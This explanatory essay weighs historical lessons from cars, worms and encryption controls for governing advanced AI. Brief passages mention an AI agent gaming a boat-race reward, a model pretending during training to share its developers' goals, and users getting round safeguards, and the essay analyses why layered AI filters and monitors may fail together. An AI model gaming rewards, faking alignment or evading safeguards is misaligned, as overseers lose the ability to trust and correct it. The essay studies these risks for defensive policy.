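# Which lessons from earlier dangerous technologies still apply to advanced AI

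## How have societies adapted to dangerous technologies that became widely available?

Dual-use tools are products and services, such as cars, email and personal computers, that have major lawful uses but can also do serious harm. When such a tool becomes cheap and common, a society can change the tool or limit who gets it. It can also accept that the tool is widely available and change other things to reduce the harm. Most societies have combined these two approaches, and their record is the main evidence on how people might live with advanced AI, meaning AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities.

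Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many users, including ones nobody supervises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, though adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, because it publishes the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run, alter and copy the model, and nobody can recall it.

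### Changing a technology and adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of managing AI risk. Capability-modifying interventions affect what AI systems can do or who can use them, such as when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or a regulator limits its release. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and changes something else in society to reduce the harm. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions to limit warming and building flood defences to reduce the damage from warming that still happens.

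Bernardi and colleagues begin their case for adaptation with the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more and smaller developers over time, perhaps eventually private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think is both impractical and undesirable. Safeguards inside models also fail, because users find prompts that get round them, small teams with access to the parameters remove them cheaply, and some developers never add them. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but within a week it had leaked onto the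 internet.

Restriction also hinders legitimate users. A model that knows no virology is of little use to a medical student as well as to a bioterrorist. Restriction still has some use, and Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside it. They also accept that rules aimed at the most advanced systems at a given time may stay workable for longer than rules tied to a fixed level of capability.

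### The path from a capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps to show where a society can step in: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person or firm. A developer builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages (development). The model becomes available to many people, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to automatically write and send messages to a company's staff (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's sensitive files (initial harm). If the company makes arms, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people could die as a result (impact).

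Capability-modifying interventions come before development or diffusion. Adaptation comes later, and takes a different form before each of the three remaining steps.

- **Avoid.** Society makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Companies could make the names and contact details of their staff difficult to find, and governments could threaten phishers with punishment.
- **Defend.** The messages go out, but fewer of them succeed. Companies could train staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspect emails, and let only a handful of people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
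- **Remedy.** The criminal gets in, but less damage follows. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones. Governments could make it less attractive for staff with the relevant unwritten know-how to go and work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of limited use without it.

Bernardi and colleagues classify punishment as avoidance, even though courts impose it after the event, because the threat of punishment has most of its effect before anyone acts.

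How much a remedy can achieve depends heavily on the type of harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay by one of the same authors, describes an insurance or compensation scheme that repays people who lose money to phishing. Such a scheme could restore most of what a fraud victim lost, but it would do very little about a copied weapon.

Resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to adapt, which they describe as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, finding and comparing possible responses, then carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they work. The cycle can stall even when the risk is well understood. Serious measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood.

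### Pedestrians on British roads

Motor traffic killed 3,722 pedestrians in Britain in 1930, according to the historian Moran's *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976*. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) puts the number for 2024 at 409, or 89% fewer. Deaths fell even though Britain has 16 times as many vehicles as between the wars, and they cover 33 times the distance, according to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world’s safest roads* (2025).

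The improvement was uneven. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 made third-party insurance compulsory and careless driving an offence, but Parliament abolished the speed limit the same year on the ground that nobody obeyed it. A limit of 30 miles per hour returned to built-up areas in 1934, along with legal provision for pedestrian crossings. In the first four months of the wartime blackout, 2,657 pedestrians died. After the war, deaths among all road users rose with traffic to a peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966, according to UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*, before beginning a long decline.

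Much of Britain's adaptation to road traffic was trial and error. Moran describes the "panda" pedestrian crossing of 1962, whose flashing lights confused drivers so much that a half-mile queue formed at one site on the first day. The government soon abandoned it. A successor, the X-way, confused people by using a white X to mean "go". The push-button pelican crossing, introduced at the end of the 1960s, lasted because people could understand it. Attempts to coerce pedestrians were less successful. In 1966 London's police painted red lines along kerbs and threatened jaywalkers with £20 fines. They warned 5,000 people in the first month but fined nobody, and gave up three months later.

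It is hard to say which measures saved lives. Pedestrian deaths were lower in every year from 1931 to 1934 than in 1930, although there was no general speed limit for most of that time, but this does not show that abolishing the limit made walking safer. Moran warns that yearly figures fluctuate and that traffic, mileage and population were all changing at once. Deaths and serious injuries among child pedestrians even rose slightly between 1964 and 1974, when many new crossings and safety campaigns were introduced. Some of the long-run fall may have happened simply because parents kept children away from traffic. According to the Department for Transport, the distance people walked rose by 21% between 2004 and 2024 while pedestrian deaths fell by 39%, so less walking cannot explain that part of the decline. All of that fall had happened by 2010, when 405 pedestrians died.

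The evidence is better for measures with a clear rule and a way to enforce it. Before 1967, British law forbade driving while incapable through drink, which police struggled to prove in court. That year Parliament set a measurable blood alcohol limit, and police began using breathalysers. Deaths in drink-driving collisions have since fallen from 1,640 a year to about 300, and these collisions have declined faster than collisions overall. Our World in Data also cites a study of 40 European cities in which 20-mile-per-hour limits cut the rate of road deaths by 37%.

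Road safety measures were expensive, inconvenient and slow to arrive. The launch of the Green Cross Code, a set of instructions for children crossing the road, cost half a million pounds in three months of 1971. Vandals destroyed 3,000 of London's first 15,000 crossing beacons within four months. Larger burdens never appeared in a budget. Drivers had to slow down, every car owner had to buy insurance, and guardrails and subways made pedestrians take longer routes. The alcohol limit came 37 years after the Act of 1930, and it took another 16 years for the law to require people in front seats to wear belts.

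### Internet worms and automatic repair

The software industry followed a similar course in about six years. In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network, struck Microsoft products. A company insider recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that some customers began to reconsider using its web-server software after the worms, Code Red and Nimda. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff that security now came before new features.

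The change was expensive from the start. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) recounts that Microsoft stopped writing new code for a month so that programmers could search the old code for faults. The trade magazine eWeek reported that more than 70 development teams left their projects for security training and that a major server product was delayed. This effort led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a fixed routine for building software. As Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes it, designers first write down how an attacker might proceed, automated tools scan the code for known kinds of error, testers try to break the product, and a team independent of the developers reviews it before release.

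Better testing did not fix software that people were already using. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a repair (a "patch") about four weeks earlier, in mid-July, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported. The worm could infect unpatched computers without their users doing anything. Microsoft responded by changing the default settings in Windows XP. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on a firewall to block unwanted network connections, and it used the update to press users to let Windows install future patches automatically. Microsoft had planned to turn on automatic updating for everyone, but eWeek reported that this was illegal in some countries, and the update instead made each user choose whether to turn it on.

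Customers bore part of the burden. The update was nearly 300 megabytes, a large download at the time, and eWeek warned companies that it could break their in-house programs. Some colleges blocked Microsoft's download site because returning students' computers had overloaded the campus network by downloading the update all at once, according to MC Press Online's *Windows XP SP2*.

A later worm, Zotob, gave some evidence that the work had succeeded. It caused havoc on unpatched machines running the older Windows 2000, but eWeek reported that Windows XP computers with Service Pack 2 were not open to remote attack through the same flaw. The comparison is fairly clean because the same attack met old and new defences at the same time. However, it covers only one worm, so it shows that a particular set of defences held, not that the internet as a whole became safer. From 2007 Microsoft also made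 its development routine available to other software makers.

Nearly all of this was what Bernardi and colleagues call defence. People could still write worms, but computers became harder to infect. It helped enormously that one company made the vulnerable software and could send the same repair to millions of machines, and that victims could usually clean their computers and keep using them. No single company could fix road safety this way, which is probably one reason it took so much longer to improve. AI is spreading faster than the car did and into more parts of life, so there may be less time for this kind of learning.

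### Seven mechanisms

Seven mechanisms provide much of the protection people have from dangerous tools in wide use. Most act at more than one point on the path to harm.

| Mechanism | How it works | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Layered defence | Several different safeguards stand in sequence, so that harm requires all of them to fail. | At any point; one set of layers can include avoidance, defence and remedy |
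| Authentication | A check proves that a message, person, device or program comes from the source it claims. | Mainly defence; avoidance where a service demands proof before it opens an account |
| Reputation | People use a record of past conduct to decide whom to trust. | Avoidance, because cheats risk their standing; defence, because others learn to ignore them |
| Anti-abuse teams | Paid staff detect, investigate and stop misuse of a service. | Avoidance and defence; diffusion where an AI company cuts off a customer |
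| Liability | Courts make people and firms pay for harm they are responsible for. | Avoidance through the threat of paying; remedy through the payment |
| Insurance | Many policyholders pay premiums that cover the losses of a few. | Remedy; avoidance or defence where the insurer insists on precautions |
| Norms | Members of a community share expectations about conduct and disapprove of those who break them. | Mainly avoidance; development and diffusion where researchers agree not to build or publish something |

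These mechanisms often depend on one another. More than 90% of Britons now call drink-driving unacceptable, whereas surveys from the late 1970s suggest that over half of male drivers did it every week. Our World in Data treats the older figure with some caution because the original survey questions are lost. Decades of harrowing advertisements helped bring about this change, but they ran alongside breath tests, driving bans and prison sentences. Publicity campaigns on their own have a mixed and often unimpressive record.

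## Which differences between AI and earlier technologies can make an old lesson fail?

Each of these protective mechanisms had preconditions, meaning facts that had to hold for it to work. Windows updates, for example, relied on a single company being able to repair millions of machines. Advanced AI differs from cars, email and personal computers in six ways that can remove such preconditions.

- **Perfect copying and no recall.** A carmaker can call faulty cars back to the garage. When Meta's Llama model leaked, every copy worked as well as the original, and Meta had no way to collect them.
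- **Generality across kinds of harm.** A breathalyser deals with one danger. One general-purpose model might help someone write a phishing email, find a hole in a hospital's software and plan laboratory work on a virus, and different institutions guard against each of these.
- **Expert skill for people who lack it.** In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Mythos found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, in a search that cost about $20,000, according to VentureBeat. With such a model, an attacker could buy skill that used to take years to learn.
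- **Speed and automation on both sides.** Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was finding flaws far faster than companies could fix them. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code.
- **Possibly unbounded harm per incident.** The panda crossing caused a half-mile queue, and the government replaced it. An engineered virus could spread around the world from a single release, which would leave little room to learn by trial and error.
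- **Action without or against a user's wishes.** An AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The example comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

### The precondition test

Four questions help to show whether an old lesson still applies.

1. What did the mechanism do, and how well did it work?
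2. Which preconditions did it depend on?
3. Which of the six differences remove those preconditions?
4. Can anyone restore them, and at what cost?

The test also applies to safeguards that failed. A safeguard that failed because a precondition was missing might work for AI if that precondition now holds. US export controls on encryption software are a useful case because critics of AI restrictions cite them as a warning.

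### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government was almost its only American user until the 1970s, according to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key, and computer networks gave businesses a reason to use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and make its work harder. Over the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) said the controls aimed to prevent exports that might contribute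 to "destabilizing military capabilities", terrorism or crime.

In the late 1990s, export rules for encryption depended on the length of the key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, so an attacker who tries every key has 65,536 times as much work to do. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* explains that exporters of products with key lengths between these two had to commit to adding "key recovery", a spare key that the authorities could request, within two years. Products with keys longer than 56 bits needed key recovery before they could be exported.

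Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users still got it, and they may have been the people who most worried the security agencies. Some evidence also suggests that US software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The controls also made people less secure, because designers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. Those options were still causing vulnerabilities in 2015, and in 2023 the same practice was implicated in flaws in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

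Export controls on encryption needed at least four conditions to work. One was that foreign companies had nothing as good to sell, but comparable products were readily available from countries with looser rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. Another was that the government could stop copies at the border. It failed to stop the spread of open-source encryption, which anyone could download, and protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts.

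The legal basis was weak too. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 1999) notes that two lower courts had decided that software was constitutionally protected speech, although the rules generally stayed in force without a Supreme Court decision. Finally, the controls depended on lawful users accepting the burden. The NSA won some support from academics after 1979 by discussing its concerns openly, but this agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption online. In September 1999 the government announced that, after a technical review, companies could export products with any key length to most customers outside "terrorist countries". The new regulations followed in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

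Open-weight AI models can be copied perfectly, so they are as hard to stop at a border as encryption software was. Foreign developers also publish capable models of their own, and Vermeer expects governments to face similar problems if they try to control open-source AI.

Hardware could restore some control, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export high-end chips, and even model weights, to most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Freethink's *Governing AGI* judges that US chip controls have partly worked. It estimates that Chinese-made chips are roughly four years behind the best from the US company Nvidia, but doubts the gap will last. Chip controls cannot recall a model that is already public, and Vermeer warns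 that they could stop working altogether if people learn to build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Vermeer thinks the security risks from encryption were probably smaller than those now under discussion for AI, so a delay that wasn't justified for encryption might be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The encryption case is good evidence that controls on published software fail to stop determined people and burden everyone else, but it is much weaker evidence against controls on the hardware developers need to train a model.

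### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and asks which features of each affected attempts to govern it.

| Technology | Does it endanger safety or security? | Does it have both military and civilian uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Can governments control physical parts of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
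| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (in the 1970s) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of the four technologies is a perfect match for AI. Vermeer thinks governments could borrow from nuclear governance if AI poses broad dangers, costs a lot to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can track. Dozens of countries could have made or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet.

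AI that is both dangerous and cheap to develop would be more like genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some DNA experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety restrictions. This self-restraint worked in a fairly small community that shared a view of the risks. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which violated his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. Vermeer writes that AI resembles "all these examples, and none of them".

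Choosing the right analogy early on is hard. The table lists no security risks for the internet because its inventors foresaw few of them, and worms became a serious problem only later. A single AI model can also move from one category to another. Training it may require a building full of trackable chips, but once its developer publishes it, it may fit on a disk. A comparison between whole technologies can therefore be right about one stage of a model's life and wrong about the next, which is a reason to compare particular safeguards and the conditions they depend on instead.

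### Is AI a "normal" technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but asked what would follow if it were wrong. In a reply also published by the Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson largely accepts their view of jobs and growth. The disagreement is about dangerous uses, where slow adoption offers little protection because an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works.

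Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical evidence from computer security. Society dealt with internet worms through better software, testing and patching, without restricting access to computers. Their other precedent is automated bug-finding tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs until something breaks. These tools have searched for flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders could use them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

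Mythos is a difficult case for this argument. VentureBeat reports that fuzzers had run a faulty section of the video software FFmpeg 5 million times without triggering the flaw, and that Mythos found it by reasoning about what the code meant. This suggests that AI can find kinds of flaw that older tools miss, as well as find familiar kinds faster. Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, says AI bug-finding would "rewrite the offense-defense balance". Defenders also have to fix what they find, and Fortune's report suggests that fixing is now the slower step.

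Schneier and Raghavan (2026) take a middle position in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They think there may be a few years of constant hacks before continuous patching becomes normal, partly because some systems will not be repaired quickly enough. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk, and that early internet attacks briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Their precedents are fairly good evidence for resilience where someone maintains the software, but weaker evidence for a hospital that runs old equipment and has nobody to patch it.

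Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, a step that many harmful acts require, so one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it. Resilience instead spreads defences across many institutions. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to the Mythos model through a contractor, which gives some support to the argument that restriction is brittle.

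Kapoor and Narayanan also object to strong restrictions because such rules often act on predicted harm, burden companies that have not themselves misused anything, and bypass the normal process of making law. But even a brittle restriction can delay misuse. They accept that limited access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. Their case is strongest against making restriction the main defence, and it allows for a temporary restriction if defenders use the time to prepare.

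Thompson's argument about emergence, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, is that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling some products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that powerful technologies, including cars and social media, often have unpredictable social effects. For example, the harms of AI companions surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation had not materialised when the guide appeared in 2025.

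This only partly answers Thompson, who worries about surprises in what the technology itself can do. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Resilience is a better answer because it does not always require predicting where a threat will come from. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the customer learned the method from an AI model or a textbook, though screening is less useful against a method nobody has thought to look for.

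The two sides disagree most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Thompson cites Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this will happen by 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this loop would make most historical comparisons irrelevant. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, citing a study which found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Smooth exponential growth can still outpace institutions, so the paper's forecast does not require a sudden jump.

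In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that AI agents can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote for their tests. Those results are evidence about the agents of 2026, and they plan to repeat the tests with better ones. If AI does begin to improve itself, earlier technologies would be a much less useful guide to how long societies have to adapt.

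### Objections to learning from history at all

One objection to the "normal" view is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. Nobody would be around to study a technology that had destroyed the world. The objection applies to the part of the view that Thompson summarises as the observation that contests between attack and defence, such as guns against armour, have settled down without destroying the world.

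Suppose that ten technologies each had a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Only about 35% of civilisations would survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but historians in every surviving civilisation would find no such catastrophe in their past. They would find the same if the risk from each technology had been 0.1%. On this reasoning, we can infer very little about how large the risks were from humanity's survival so far. Similarly, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be the result of good controls, luck or both.

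Survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave no survivors. Historians can still count road deaths and compare computers that received an update with those that did not. If a safeguard reduced harm in such a comparison, the result holds even though only survivors could study it. Survivorship bias therefore weakens the claim that societies always cope much more than it weakens evidence about how a particular safeguard works. It matters most for dangers so large that there are no smaller versions to learn from.

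The other objection is that societies have often adapted only after decades of severe harm, so adaptation that succeeds in the long run can still fail the people who live through the transition. Peacetime road deaths in Britain peaked 36 years after the Road Traffic Act of 1930. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Thompson says meatpacking and coal mining also went through "safety chaos" before regulation caught up.

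People can sometimes adapt to a new danger quickly. *Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on AI forecasting, notes that many early predictions about COVID-19 wrongly assumed that society would carry on as before. The response was late, clumsy and costly, but most hospitals avoided the collapse that many had expected. The essay accepts that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, are controlled by a few people or organizations, and emerge very suddenly. The pandemic was also a visible threat that grew over weeks, whereas a single catastrophic attack might give no such warning.

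Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare before harm occurs. That takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience therefore has a demanding precondition too, since institutions must be able to act before a disaster makes the need obvious.

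## When do several imperfect layers of defence add up?

Spreading defences across many institutions protects people only if those defences do not all fail together. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, describes layered defences against surgery on the wrong side of the body. Radiologists follow a convention for marking left and right, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and staff check the records and the mark again in the operating room. Each check can catch mistakes the others miss. But if someone mislabels the scan and the later checks rely on it, all three can pass the same mistake.

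### Defence in depth and Swiss cheese

Engineers call this "defence in depth", a term they took from the military. In the First World War, the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy breaking through the front line, according to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Those responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, also thought in "lines of defense". They had trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a backup to the backup shutdown system that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. By 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission was arguing that the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (NRC, 2016).

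The modern definition adds an important word, "independent". *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes "consecutive and independent levels of protection".

The best-known image of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who in *Human error* compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes or rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Designers and managers create these conditions, which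 can lie dormant for years. Reason wanted organisations to concentrate on latent conditions because these can be found and fixed before an accident.

Critics object that the model leaves out how the layers affect one another. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the dispute. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, complained that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued that it encourages people to check each part separately and neglect the system as a whole. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics concentrated on Reason's simplified drawing from 2000. His earlier diagrams had shown management decisions weakening the barriers directly.

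Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, also defends the model, but he accepts that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes makes the rest fail. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, possibly for a small number of organisational reasons, rather than because of an extremely improbable coincidence. This defends Reason well, but it also makes counting layers a poor way to estimate safety, because a company that cuts its maintenance budget can weaken every layer at once.

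### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If the layers are independent, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so the share that gets past all three is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that affects all three layers. That shared cause lets 1% of attacks through every layer. Each layer also misses about 9% of attacks for its own reasons, and all three miss the same attack this way about 0.07% of the time (0.09³). In total, about 1.07% of attacks get through, nearly 11 times as many as before, although each layer still misses about 10%. The extra failures are common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason.

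| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if all failures are independent | Attacks that get through if a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The second layer helps a lot in both cases. After the third, more layers of the same kind do almost nothing, because the total can't fall below the 1% that the shared cause lets through. Halving each of the three layers' separate failures would reduce the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving the shared failures would reduce it to about 0.6%, even if every layer still missed 10% of attacks overall.

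Adding layers also blocks more lawful users. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of them, and those errors are independent, nearly 6% will be blocked by at least one layer.

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is an example of failures with a shared cause. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant's engineered systems did remarkably well under conditions considerably worse than they were designed for. But the plant's defence in depth relied on measures such as the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one component fails, and the tsunami disabled many components at once. The IAEA's advisers have a similar worry about small modular reactors, because several may stand on one site and share a control room.

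### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Leveson had tested the assumption of independence long before she criticised Reason. Software engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two fail on the same input, which should be very rare if their failures are independent.

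*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The students worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

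Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the tests. At these rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities had the same faults, so distance did not prevent shared mistakes. Experience did not prevent them either, because the most experienced real-time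 programmer also made several mistakes that others had made. A possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that the usual calculation can exaggerate how reliable several versions are, not that using several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

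It is also very hard to prove that layers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Ten independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through one attack in ten billion, but nobody could run enough tests to check that figure.

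Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method used to be expensive because each version needed its own programmers. A language model can write many versions cheaply, but they will only protect against one another's mistakes if those mistakes differ.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

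Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
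| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

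Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison with humans. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. Earlier research on other forecasts found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

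Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of this difference probably reflects reasonable agreement about weak candidates rather than shared error, but the models' rankings were far from independent.

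### Layers built from similar models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that a developer might combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters on what users type and what the model writes, and monitors that watch for misuse. It finds that attacks on AI safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often. If all of these layers rely on similar language models, one unusual request could get past several layers for the same reason.

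Kim and colleagues found something close to this when they used one model to grade another. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. These experiments make independence a poor default assumption, but none of them tested safeguards against misuse, so we can't infer from them how many failures a real set of AI filters would share.

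Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave safely. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the cheaper techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

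- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

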